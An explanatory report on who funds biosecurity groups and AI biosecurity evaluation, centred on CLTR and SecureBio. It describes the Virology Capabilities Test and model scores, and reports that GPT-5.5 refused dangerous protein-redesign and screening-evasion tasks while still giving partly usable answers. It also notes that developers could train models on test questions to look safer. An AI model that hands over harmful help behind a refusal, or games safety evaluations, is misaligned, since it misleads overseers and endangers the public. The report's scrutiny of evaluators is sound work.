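Open Philanthropy added $86,981 in June 2024 for the centre's Health Security Scholars programme, which supports people early in health security policy careers, according to Longterm Wiki's *John Hopkins Center for Health Security — Health Security Scholars (2024)*. The three-year, $10 million grant ended in March 2026 if it started when Open Philanthropy awarded it. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving renewed it.

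### How independent the funders are

Founders Pledge, Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving are separate organisations connected by both money and people, but there is no sign that any of them decides another's grants. In its 2026 appeals, IBBIS credited Founders Pledge and Sentinel but did not mention Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving.

Open Philanthropy has funded Founders Pledge itself. According to Open Philanthropy, its grants include $1.5 million in 2020, $1 million in 2021 and $2.25 million in 2023, all for general support, and $250,000 for a project called the Multiplier Initiative. These four grants total $5 million, not counting an earlier grant in 2018.

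Open Philanthropy's 2023 general support may have paid some of the Founders Pledge staff who studied and recommended IBBIS that year, but these grants do not show that its money reached IBBIS. Founders Pledge says that its members and other donors fund it, and it is unclear how much of its budget Open Philanthropy covered. The $950 million that members have donated is their giving to charity, so it does not indicate the size of Founders Pledge's own budget.

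Piers Millett also had a connection to Open Philanthropy before he ran IBBIS. He was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had funded. In 2017 he and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which argued that reducing the risk of human extinction could be a better use of money than reducing smaller biological risks, even if extinction was unlikely. Snyder-Beattie is now the managing director of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund, which has given more than $260 million in over 140 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*.

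Founders Pledge called the paper "seminal" and cited it as evidence that Millett would focus on the worst risks. It referred readers to its own guide to catastrophic biological risks for the wider case for the grant. Snyder-Beattie and Monrad, who was then at Effective Giving, had both reviewed that guide before publication. Founders Pledge's advice to donors about IBBIS was therefore based partly on ideas that people at two other funders had written or checked.

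This doesn't show that Snyder-Beattie recommended IBBIS to anyone. Biosecurity has few specialists, and a careful funder would want some of them to read its research. It also isn't suspicious for two experts on catastrophic risks to have written a paper together. But the connections make the funders' judgements less independent than their separate accounts suggest. Agreement between three funders who have read the same papers and consulted the same people is weaker evidence that an organisation deserves money than agreement between three strangers would be.

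Having several funders gives the nonprofits some protection against losing one, but less if the funders tend to change their minds together. For example, if specialists came to believe that DNA screening no longer worked well, Sentinel and Coefficient Giving might both cut their support for it at about the same time.

People also move between the organisations that give money and those that receive it. Janika Schmitt, who runs Sentinel's new programme, once held a fellowship at the Hopkins centre, according to MATS's *Janika Schmitt*. Jaime Yassif had earlier moved from Open Philanthropy to NTI, and in 2024 she helped to bring Sentinel into an NTI project. NTI, a nonprofit, was shaping how Sentinel, a funder, made its decisions, because Sentinel was one of the first signatories of NTI's Bio Funders Compact, whose members promise to check proposed research for biosecurity risks before paying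 for it.

Alexanian's move is the most direct of these connections. She left IBBIS to lead the DNA security programme at Sentinel, which has been funding IBBIS. She knows the software and the companies that use it, and Monrad and colleagues write that no one in the world is better suited to the job. She will also be well placed to influence whether Sentinel supports IBBIS or groups that compete with it for money. Monrad and colleagues do not explain how Sentinel will handle requests from IBBIS.

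## Who financed the British groups, 2019 to 2026

Open Philanthropy awarded about $5.1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank on extreme risks, in August 2024. This was after the government had published its 2023 Biological Security Strategy and two months before it issued guidance on screening DNA orders. Before the grant, CLTR's largest recorded donor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's main channel for giving.

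### CLTR's income

In the first half of 2021, Tallinn gave CLTR, then called Alpenglow, $1,013,000 in general support through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, received the money on the group's behalf, so a search for payments to CLTR could miss it. It is unclear who paid for the group's work before 2021.

Tallinn may not have picked CLTR personally. A changing group of assessors makes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. They consider the donors' priorities but may support work outside them.

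By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CLTR over $2.8 million, according to CLTR's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects connected with effective altruism, had given $100,000. CLTR's 2022 annual report also mentioned over £1 million from an unnamed private foundation. If that foundation gave slightly more than £1 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided about two-thirds of the recorded money.

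Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was for £4 million over three years, or about £1.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy also promised to match what CLTR raised from other donors, up to another £3 million (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*). If CLTR raised enough to claim the full match, it would receive £10 million in total, including the other donors' gifts. Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* gives the same figures, and CLTR confirmed the grant in October 2024 in *New grant announcement and match fund now live*. Open Philanthropy's grant list includes only the first £4 million, converted into dollars.

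| Donor | Amount | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $2.8 million | By June 2022 | Second-hand |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | By June 2022 | Second-hand |
| Unnamed private foundation | Over £1 million | By 2022 | CLTR's annual report, quoted second-hand |
| Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years | August 2024 | Funder and recipient |
| Open Philanthropy, matching other gifts | Up to £3 million | 2024 onwards | Funder and recipient |

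The 2024 grant was probably Open Philanthropy's first direct grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), or at least its first large one. Open Philanthropy often mentions its earlier support for a group when it announces a new grant, and it mentioned none in this case. The grant was for general support and came under both AI and biosecurity, so nobody outside CLTR can tell how much went to biological risks.

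Founders Pledge recommended CLTR to its members in August 2023, and some of them may have donated to it. Sentinel Bio has paid for research on the subjects CLTR works on, but it is unclear whether it has funded CLTR.

### Cambridge and other British groups

Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. It is unclear who paid for CSER's biosecurity work, and Tallinn's role as a co-founder is not evidence that he did. CSER had close ties to CLTR, whose chief executive and director were both research affiliates at CSER in 2021.

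The Tony Blair Institute, which works on a much broader range of policy, has also urged ministers to introduce "robust safeguards around DNA synthesis" and carry out the 2023 strategy faster. RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee, worked with CLTR on a review of AI tools for designing biological molecules, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave roughly $43,000 to Wilton Park, the Foreign Office's conference centre, for a retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Coefficient Giving.

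### What CLTR asked for in 2021

CLTR published its main list of proposals in June 2021. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, asked the government to do four things about biological risks:

- Make one body responsible for preparing for every kind of biological threat, at a cost of about £1 million a year.
- Offer a prize of about £3 million for software that helps doctors use metagenomics, which means sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find an unexpected germ.
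- Set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council of officials, academics and companies, and appoint a liaison officer between biologists and the security services, for another £1 million a year.
- Ensure that companies screen all DNA orders, and regulate the machines that make DNA.

On the last point, they suggested that companies follow guidelines such as those from SecureDNA, which Open Philanthropy was helping to fund. They wanted Britain to push for regulation if voluntary screening did not cover the whole industry.

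Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, who later ran IBBIS, contributed to the biosecurity chapter. All three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Open Philanthropy may therefore have indirectly supported the report by paying part of their salaries, three years before it gave CLTR any large grant. There is no sign that it asked for any of the report's proposals.

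Several of the report's ideas predated it. Nelson and Lewis had proposed a national institute for biological security in 2020. *IR Call for Evidence*, a submission to the government's Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, had recommended a Biosecurity Leadership Council and regulation of DNA synthesis machines. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee on national security called for a "dedicated national centre for biosecurity". The government did not accept that proposal in its reply of March 2021.

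### The 2023 Biological Security Strategy

The government had already published a Biological Security Strategy in 2018, before CLTR made these proposals. Ord and colleagues cited it as evidence that Britain was vulnerable to accidents and attacks as well as natural outbreaks, and acknowledged that the government had announced a review of it. So CLTR cannot have originated the decision to write a new strategy, though it could still have influenced the contents.

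The UK government asked for evidence between February and April 2022 and received 61 responses on behalf of 118 people and organisations. It said it had passed material from the responses to its policy teams to inform the new strategy. Academics made up 46% of the 118 and industry 19%, according to Freshfields' *UK biological security strategy*.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was one of the groups that responded. CSER says its researchers and colleagues from several other universities proposed a central body to organise British biosecurity. This was similar to CLTR's first proposal, made the year before. When several groups ask for the same thing, the government's later agreement is weak evidence that any one of them influenced it.

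The UK's refreshed Biological Security Strategy came out on 12 June 2023, with 15 outcomes to achieve by 2030. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) welcomed it in *Publication of the refreshed Biological Security Strategy*. *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues), a joint reply from CLTR, CSER researchers and Millett, particularly praised the promise of formal leadership and clear responsibility for biosecurity across government. This met at least part of what both groups had wanted from a central body.

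The government also expanded the use of metagenomics, in this case through the health service. By July 2026, 18 NHS sites were using it to diagnose severe respiratory illness in an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a yearly progress report. CLTR had argued for the technology, but hospitals and health officials had their own reasons to want faster diagnoses.

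In its first progress report on the strategy, the UK Government presented it as a response to the lessons of Covid-19. Officials had good reason to prefer that explanation to lobbying by think tanks, but it is also more plausible, because the pandemic had killed tens of thousands of people in Britain and cost the government over £300 billion in 2020 alone.

### The DNA screening guidance

CLTR had a more direct part in the work on DNA screening. In October 2023 it ran a workshop on the subject for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with people from universities, government and industry. Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, recommended that the government proceed in four steps:

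1. Publish guidance on how to check orders and customers, and on how to report suspicious orders.
2. Provide resources such as shared databases, so that companies would not bear the whole cost.
3. Work out which methods are best, using performance standards and undercover tests.
4. Make screening a legal duty.

A year later the department took the first step and published voluntary guidance. In July 2026 the government said it would decide within 12 months whether to make the guidance a legal requirement. It had surveyed companies and users about how far they were following the guidance, and was also considering legislation on the biological risks of AI.

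The order of events fits CLTR's advice, but the government might well have followed the same order anyway. The United States already had its own guidance, which the workshop discussed, and voluntary rules are a common first step for a government that does not want to burden a young industry. British anti-terrorism law already listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the department cited that list in the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. If the department asked for the workshop, it was interested in screening before it heard the recommendations.

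CLTR had access to Parliament too. Sophie Rose of CLTR and Piers Millett of IBBIS testified together to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in April 2024 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Two of the committee members present, Martin Rees and Pauline Neville-Jones, had endorsed *Future Proof* in 2021, so the witnesses had sympathetic listeners. But the committee could only advise the government.

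The clearest official acknowledgement of CLTR's access to officials came in February 2026, after a member of the House of Lords asked what the government thought of a CLTR study on the costs and benefits of DNA screening. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, replied that the department "regularly engages" CLTR, which belongs to its advisory panel on responsible innovation, and had invited CLTR to present the study that January (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026)). Vallance chaired the panel. In his reply, he did not assess the study or credit CLTR with any part of the guidance.

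CLTR probably had more influence on the details of the guidance than on the decision to issue it. The workshop took place ten months before Open Philanthropy's award, so the award cannot have paid for it. CLTR's earlier donors probably paid for the staff involved, though the department may have covered some of the cost.

The 2024 grant could have supported the cost-benefit study that CLTR published in December 2025. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite a British analysis, probably this one, as finding about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. They expect a similar result in the United States and use the British figure to argue for compulsory screening there. Sentinel Bio commissioned a comparable study of the European Union from RAND, *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which compared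 voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and compulsory rules. Donors were paying for the economic case for regulation while governments were still deciding whether to regulate.

### Public money beside private money

The British government spends far more on biological security than these donors do. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk put the allocation for the 2023 strategy at £1.5 billion a year. Open Philanthropy's grant to CLTR is about £1.3 million a year, less than a thousandth of that, and some of it pays for work on AI and general risk management.

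Most of the public money pays for things that no think tank could provide. The government has announced over £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for Weybridge and £580 million for the defence laboratories at Porton Down. It has also set aside £15 million, more than three times Open Philanthropy's firm commitment to CLTR, to encourage and test new ways of filling gaps in the country's defences.

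The comparison is a poor measure of influence, because advice costs little compared with the spending it can affect. A policy group with a budget of a few million pounds could justify its cost by slightly improving how officials spend a billion, which is why Open Philanthropy had favoured advocacy from the start. Such a group could also have no effect, and the size of its budget would not show whether it had one.

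### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest single commitment to AI and biosecurity in Britain was the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026. Its funding consists of £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will be an independent nonprofit and will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments.

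Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are not giving cash. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that develops AI for biology, will collaborate on research without a stated sum.

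A credit lets the lab use a company's models for free, up to a certain value. The lab cannot use it to pay a virologist, buy a freezer or rent a building. It also cannot spend the credit on a competitor's model, even if that model turns out to be better at the work.

The value of credits to the lab depends on what it would have bought without them. Suppose it would have spent £10 million of its public money on AI models over five years. Free credits would let it spend that £10 million on staff or equipment instead. If the whole £200 million came as credits, the other £190 million would buy extra use that the lab would not have paid full price for. If that extra use is worth 20p in the pound to the lab, it adds £38 million, bringing the total benefit to £48 million, about a quarter of the announced figure.

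These numbers are invented, and the true value could be much higher. A lab that ran large teams of AI agents day and night could use a great deal of computing. Access may also matter more than credits. Developers restrict what their models will do with dangerous biology, so a lab working on vaccines may need permission it could not buy as an ordinary customer. But if the lab used only a fraction of its credits, most of the £200 million would have no practical value.

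The companies probably charge customers more than it costs to run the models, so £100 million of credits would cost a company less than giving £100 million in cash. The difference shrinks when computing capacity is scarce, because the company may have to turn away paying customers to serve the lab. Neither company has said how it valued its contribution.

The government did not give a start date or a director for the lab, or say how many years the public £100 million must cover. It would come to £20 million a year over five years, or £10 million a year over ten. Even £10 million a year is several times Open Philanthropy's yearly grant to CLTR.

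### Whether philanthropy prepared the ground for the lab

The lab's first tasks resemble some of CLTR's older proposals. In 2021 Ord and colleagues suggested that a National Centre for Biosecurity help develop defences against biological threats, especially tests that can detect a germ without being designed for that particular one. CLTR had also spent years telling officials to treat AI and biology together as extreme risks, and by 2026 it had a seat on a government panel.

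There is no direct evidence, however, that CLTR or any of its donors proposed the lab. The government had set itself the aims of faster vaccines and earlier detection after Covid-19. The Cabinet Office compared the lab to the AI Security Institute, an existing government body, and launched it alongside public health, animal health and defence agencies that had worked on biological threats for years. The lab was also part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, announced just before the Budget, so the Treasury and the AI companies may have shaped it more than any biosecurity group.

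Philanthropists may have helped to keep biological risks on the agenda, but the government could probably have created the lab without them. The Cabinet Office says it intends the lab to have both philanthropic and public funding, but it has not named any donors.

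## Who pays SecureBio to test AI models, 2022 to 2026

SecureBio first funded its tests of AI models from donations for its general work. By 2026, AI companies were paying for some tests of their own models. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, had also given SecureBio $17.2 million to detect pathogens. That grant was nearly twice the combined total of Open Philanthropy's six known grants to SecureBio.

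### Open Philanthropy's six grants

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $1,420,937 over three years | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology |
| August 2023 | $570,000 | Early warning of pathogens |
| November 2024 | $4,000,000 over three years | General support |
| February 2025 | $3,430,000 | The Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's detection programme |
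| March 2025 | $37,000 | A study of how a group of experts performs on the Virology Capabilities Test |
| March 2025 | $18,550 | An online dashboard of AI models' scores on biology tests |

Open Philanthropy originally set the 2023 award at $340,000, and raised it by about two-thirds in October 2024.

The six grants total $9,476,487. Only the last two, totaling $55,550 (about 0.6%), were specifically for AI testing. Another $4,000,000 was for detecting pathogens, which has little to do with chatbots.

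The remaining $5.4 million, which SecureBio could have spent partly on AI, consists of the general support and the 2022 grant, whose purpose was broad enough to cover AI models that help with biology. If SecureBio had spent all of it on AI, the share would be about 58% instead of 0.6%. The real figure is probably far from both, since SecureBio had other programmes to pay for.

There may also be a seventh grant. Mueller and Donoughe report that the AI team secured a multi-year grant of unstated size from Coefficient Giving in 2025, which allowed it to hire and to plan further ahead. This may be the general support awarded in late 2024, or a later grant that would make the total above too low. The AI team tripled in size in 2025, so it must have had more money from some source.

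### Paying for AI work out of general funds

In January 2024, two SecureBio managers told SoGive, a group that advises donors, that SecureBio's AI work cost about $700,000 every six months. The money paid for a team leader, a policy scientist, a research assistant and outside contractors, among others. SecureBio was using its core funds and could do so only until March or April, according to SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*. After that it would have to cut back, although it could restart fairly easily because contractors did much of the work.

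The managers thought new donations would do the most good if spent on AI testing. They also told SoGive that AI was not yet likely to create new pandemic risks, which probably made it harder to raise money for the testing.

SecureBio's core funding came from several donors. It took in $4.32 million in 2023 and spent $2.85 million, according to Cause IQ's *Securebio*, a summary of its tax return. Only $18,529 of its income came from selling services, so even if AI companies paid all of that, they provided less than half a percent of the total.

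Grantable's *Securebio Inc* lists $4.6 million in grants to SecureBio in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, which pays most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $1.93 million, or 42%. The Aphorism Foundation gave $1.16 million, Founders Pledge gave $890,159, and the Waking Up Foundation gave $270,000.

SecureBio probably depended less on Open Philanthropy in 2023 than these figures suggest. The filings count the whole three-year grant from November 2022 as 2023 income, and it makes up a third of that year's total. If SecureBio spent the grant evenly over the three years, it covered only about a sixth of 2023 costs. About $750,000 of the 2023 donations came from donors not named in these records, and individuals may have given much of it.

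In 2023 Aphorism and Founders Pledge gave SecureBio a combined $1.7 million in general support, more than Open Philanthropy's whole three-year grant, so they may have paid for at least as much of the early AI testing as Open Philanthropy did. The FTX Future Fund's $1.2 million award from 2022 may also have paid for some of it, if SecureBio received the money and kept it.

The tax return describes work on DNA screening, germ-killing ultraviolet light and wastewater, but not AI. The AI work may still have been significant, because American charities need to describe only their three largest programmes on the form.

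It is unclear who paid for the AI work between April 2024, when the core funds were due to run short, and November 2024, when Open Philanthropy gave $4 million. SecureBio published its best-known test in April 2025, so the work did continue.

### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had also funded. The two organisations wrote the test's 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

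The questions cover problems in a virology laboratory, such as growing viruses, altering their genes and keeping cells alive to infect. Many of the answers are things people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. Some questions include an image, because a virologist often has to judge what has gone wrong by looking. The questions exclude general molecular biology and anything openly hazardous, and concentrate on methods that are useful in ordinary research but that someone could also misuse.

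The test is multiple choice, but a question can have several correct answers, and a person or model must select all of them to score. On a question with five statements, someone guessing true or false for each would get all five right only about 3% of the time, and an expert who judged four correctly would get no credit.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that experts averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% overall, and it beat 94% of the experts when compared with each one on the questions that expert had answered.

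Scores have risen steadily since then. The figures below come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks published results, and from SecureBio's own reports.

| Model | Release or test date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
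| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so, according to SecureBio. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version that SecureBio designed to be harder to answer by shortcuts. The similar scores suggest that shortcuts don't explain much of the model's lead over the experts.

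Figures from different reports may not be directly comparable. The 61% leaves out questions that the model refused to answer. Developers also run the test themselves, sometimes using only some of the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It counts 279 questions in the full test, while SecureBio counts 322.

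A beginner who had no virologist to ask in 2022 can now ask a model that scores higher on the VCT than any expert SecureBio has tested. But the VCT measures only knowledge, so a model that scores 61% where experts score 22% isn't three times as good as a virologist.

### Who paid for the test

Open Philanthropy made no grant specifically for writing the VCT's questions. SecureBio probably paid for its share of that work from general funds, which include Open Philanthropy's money, and the Center for AI Safety may have covered some of the cost.

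The two small grants of March 2025 paid for additions to the original test. One, for $37,000, funded a study of virologists answering the questions as a group, since people in a laboratory can ask each other for help. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* says this would help put the models' scores in context. That grant came only a month before the first results, so it can't have paid for the original test. The other, for $18,550, funded a website where anyone could follow the scores.

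Public money now pays for some use of the test. SecureBio belongs to a group led by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI that won a three-year contract from the European Commission. SecureBio will add the VCT to the Commission's system for assessing AI models, write new biology tests and measure how experts perform on them. It also has a research contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

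### Money from AI companies

The first VCT results showed that testing models after their release was too slow. Publicly available models had overtaken the experts many months before the researchers could confirm it. In publishing the results in 2025, the researchers gave this delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before launch. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, so an evaluator needs the company's cooperation and often asks it to cover the costs as well.

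OpenAI paid SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment, according to Jeff Kaufman, who works on SecureBio's detection programme. He says companies usually cover these costs when SecureBio tests their models. Neither he nor SecureBio has published the amount.

Companies also pay SecureBio for other work. Several license its tests, and some have hired it to check the quality of evaluations or measure how experts perform on them. SecureBio has also given developers lists of dangerous biological topics and datasets for removing such material before training a model. Mueller and Donoughe say that this work directly influenced the design of several leading models.

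That creates a conflict of interest even when SecureBio tests a model for free. If SecureBio helps a company remove dangerous knowledge from a model and then finds that the model still has it, SecureBio is reporting partly on its own failure, and its reputation is at stake.

The AI Safety Fund, which pools money from companies and philanthropists, gave SecureBio a grant to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million. Its supporters included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. SecureBio was one of 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million in a later round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum did not publish individual amounts, but an equal share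 would have been over $450,000. Mueller and Donoughe mention several grants from the Forum, including one for operational security.

Pooling money makes it harder for any one company to reward or punish an evaluator. But the fund has become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed it until mid-2025, when Meridian announced it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, then took over.

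SecureBio also receives donations from employees of Anthropic, whose models it tests. Anthropic doesn't decide where their money goes, but many people who work at AI companies own shares in them, and few would want to fund a report that embarrassed their employer. Kaufman lists these donations among the conflicts of interest that SecureBio has to manage, but does not give the total.

Philanthropic funding also creates pressure, probably in the opposite direction. Donors who support SecureBio because they fear engineered pandemics might lose interest if its tests kept showing that AI models were harmless. An evaluator with both kinds of income has reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, and these may not cancel out.

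### The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million

The largest grant began with a conversation in May 2025 between Kaufman and Yo Shavit, who worked on national security policy at OpenAI. Shavit was thinking about how to prepare for models that could seriously help an attacker start a pandemic. When Kaufman told his colleagues about the conversation, their main response was that OpenAI could begin by not making such models.

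Kaufman thought this was reasonable, but also thought other companies would build them if OpenAI stopped. He explained SecureBio's detection work to Shavit, who introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders. Shavit and Zaremba then moved from the company to the OpenAI Foundation, where they continued the discussions. SecureBio announced the grant in August 2026, about 15 months after the first call.

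SecureBio's Detection division looks for unknown viruses in wastewater and nasal swabs, including any that an attacker has designed to escape ordinary tests. SecureBio and its partners had already used money from Coefficient Giving and others to expand the sampling and build software to spot signs of genetic engineering. But it took 14 days to get a result from a sample, and a fast-spreading virus could infect many people in that time.

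SecureBio plans to use the OpenAI Foundation's money to:

- cut the 14 days to three, mainly by transporting samples faster, automating their preparation and processing the data more quickly;
- increase the amount of sequencing to an average of 80 billion read pairs a week (a read pair is two short readings from the ends of one piece of genetic material);
- collect nasal swabs in three more cities;
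- look for weaknesses that would let an attacker's virus escape detection.

Most of this requires better organisation and more supplies, not scientific breakthroughs. The laboratory could already handle more than 80 samples a week but was processing far fewer because the materials were expensive. SecureBio says a system to protect a whole country would need much more money.

The $17.2 million is more than four times what Open Philanthropy had awarded specifically for SecureBio's detection work, and about four times SecureBio's entire income in 2023. SecureBio may spend it only on Detection, so it should not count as money for testing AI models. It still matters to those tests because SecureBio's AI team evaluates OpenAI's products while another SecureBio team depends on money from a foundation closely tied to OpenAI.

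### Kaufman's account of the conflict

Kaufman worried about this before he agreed to work with Shavit. He argues that the AI team has its own leaders, budget and deliverables, and that the grant gives neither OpenAI nor its foundation any formal control over what SecureBio says. He says Shavit did not want to influence the AI team either, and that Shavit asked to review SecureBio's policies to make sure they were strong enough.

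He admits that the foundation and the company are close. The foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and the two have almost the same board members. The AI team might therefore be lenient with OpenAI, hoping the foundation would give Detection more money later.

His best evidence that this hasn't happened is the GPT-5.5 assessment of April 2026. The two sides had been discussing the grant for months and the signs were good, but the foundation had not yet decided. The leaders of the AI team knew this and still published several criticisms of OpenAI's model.

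The most serious finding concerned GPT-5.5's refusals. SecureBio's ABLE test asks a model to carry out steps in redesigning a protein that someone could misuse. GPT-5.5 often said it couldn't help, suggested a safer task, and then did that task in a way that also answered the original question. On one of the nine tasks, it refused in every run, yet some of its answers still earned marks. In a separate test on getting past DNA screening, it usually submitted a partly correct answer even when it had refused to help.

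Kaufman describes the safeguards on these tests as illusory, but SecureBio's published assessment is gentler. In the detailed results, SecureBio clearly reported, with an example, that refusals could contain usable answers. It left this finding, which Kaufman considers the most important, out of its opening summary. In that summary, SecureBio calls the model's refusals "relatively robust" and says that rewording the question could weaken them.

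There are innocent explanations. The summary's description of the refusals was based on about 22 hours of conversation between three SecureBio scientists and the model, which did usually steer them away from dangerous details. OpenAI had also turned off a separate filter for the test, so the model would have had more safeguards in ordinary use. The report is good evidence that the pending grant did not stop SecureBio from publishing bad news, but weaker evidence that the grant did not affect how prominently SecureBio presented it.

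SecureBio has continued to criticise OpenAI's models. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology questions, while the best models refused over 90%. SecureBio nevertheless writes at the end of the introduction that it expects its analysis to help OpenAI "continue to deploy AI models that lessen the risk of biological misuse".

The GPT-6.2 Astra assessment, which SecureBio carried out after receiving the grant, is more reassuring. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filters turned off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help with evading DNA screening, whereas previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request, and SecureBio published an account of the whole episode on 2 December.

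In this case, testing led directly to a safer model. But SecureBio had little reason to hide the problem by the time it published, because OpenAI had fixed it and the account reflected fairly well on the company. A harder test of SecureBio's independence would be whether it published a serious fault that OpenAI had declined to fix.

Kaufman considers OpenAI's payment for the GPT-5.5 test a more direct conflict of interest than the foundation's grant, because the grant goes to another division, while a developer's payment goes to the team that judges the model. He doesn't expect anyone to demand a favourable report, but he worries that evaluators will gradually become more generous, perhaps without noticing. He has asked readers to speak up if SecureBio seems unfairly kind to OpenAI or Anthropic, or unfairly harsh to prove its independence. If anyone used Detection's funding to pressure the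 AI team, he says, he would make it public and resign if necessary.

His other objection to the grant is that better detection might make AI companies feel the world is safer and put less effort into their own safeguards. He thinks this effect would be small, because companies also worry about lawsuits, regulation and their reputations, and because early detection deals with only part of the danger. He is more worried that OpenAI will point to the grant when critics ask it to slow down.

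### What SecureBio's conflict policy cannot prevent

Under its published rules for testing models, SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and promises to disclose in every public report which it has done. It never accepts payment that depends on the result, and it chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. A company can read a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it can't have a result removed for being embarrassing.

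SecureBio also has rules to protect its test questions. It keeps some completely private, does not give developers the answers to its private tests, and forbids companies to train models on any of its questions. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to refuse exactly the questions in the test, making the model look safer than it was.

These rules work well against obvious abuses, such as a bonus for a good result or a company removing a bad one, but they are much less useful against the kind of influence Kaufman expects.

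Even if a company pays SecureBio regardless of the result, it could stop inviting SecureBio to test its models after a harsh report. SecureBio would then lose both the income and the access, and no policy of its own could prevent that. OpenAI, for example, decides whether SecureBio sees its next model, which versions it sees and for how long. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days. SecureBio promises to say publicly when its access was too limited, but it can't do so if it is never invited to run the test.

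SecureBio also keeps some discretion over what it publishes. It plans to release its own reports on unreleased models "when necessary and helpful for transparency and integrity", and only where publication is appropriate. This is reasonable because some findings would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't count the tests SecureBio chose not to write about.

The wording of a report is even harder to control. A score of 52% is the same whoever pays, but someone has to decide whether to call refusals "relatively robust" and whether to put a problem in the summary or on a later page. SecureBio could follow all its rules and still make those decisions slightly more in its funders' favor each year.

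The two divisions are also not entirely separate. Ben Mueller, who co-wrote the AI team's review of 2025, is executive director of all of SecureBio and presumably wants both divisions to do well. The AI team also helped Detection build a tool that sorts through suspicious genetic sequences. The OpenAI Foundation's money can go only to Detection, but it may free some of SecureBio's general funds for AI work, as restricted grants often do. As a hypothetical example, if Detection had been using $500,000 a year of general support and the new grant covered those costs, SecureBio could move the $500,000 to the AI team without breaking the grant's conditions.

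Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, has a stricter rule. It asks companies to pay a fair market price for evaluations, and refuses any other grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test (Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*). Under the same rule, SecureBio could not take a detection grant from OpenAI itself. Whether it could take one from the OpenAI Foundation would depend on whether the two count as one organisation. Apollo received a grant from the AI Safety Fund in the same round as SecureBio, so it apparently doesn't apply its rule to money pooled by several companies.

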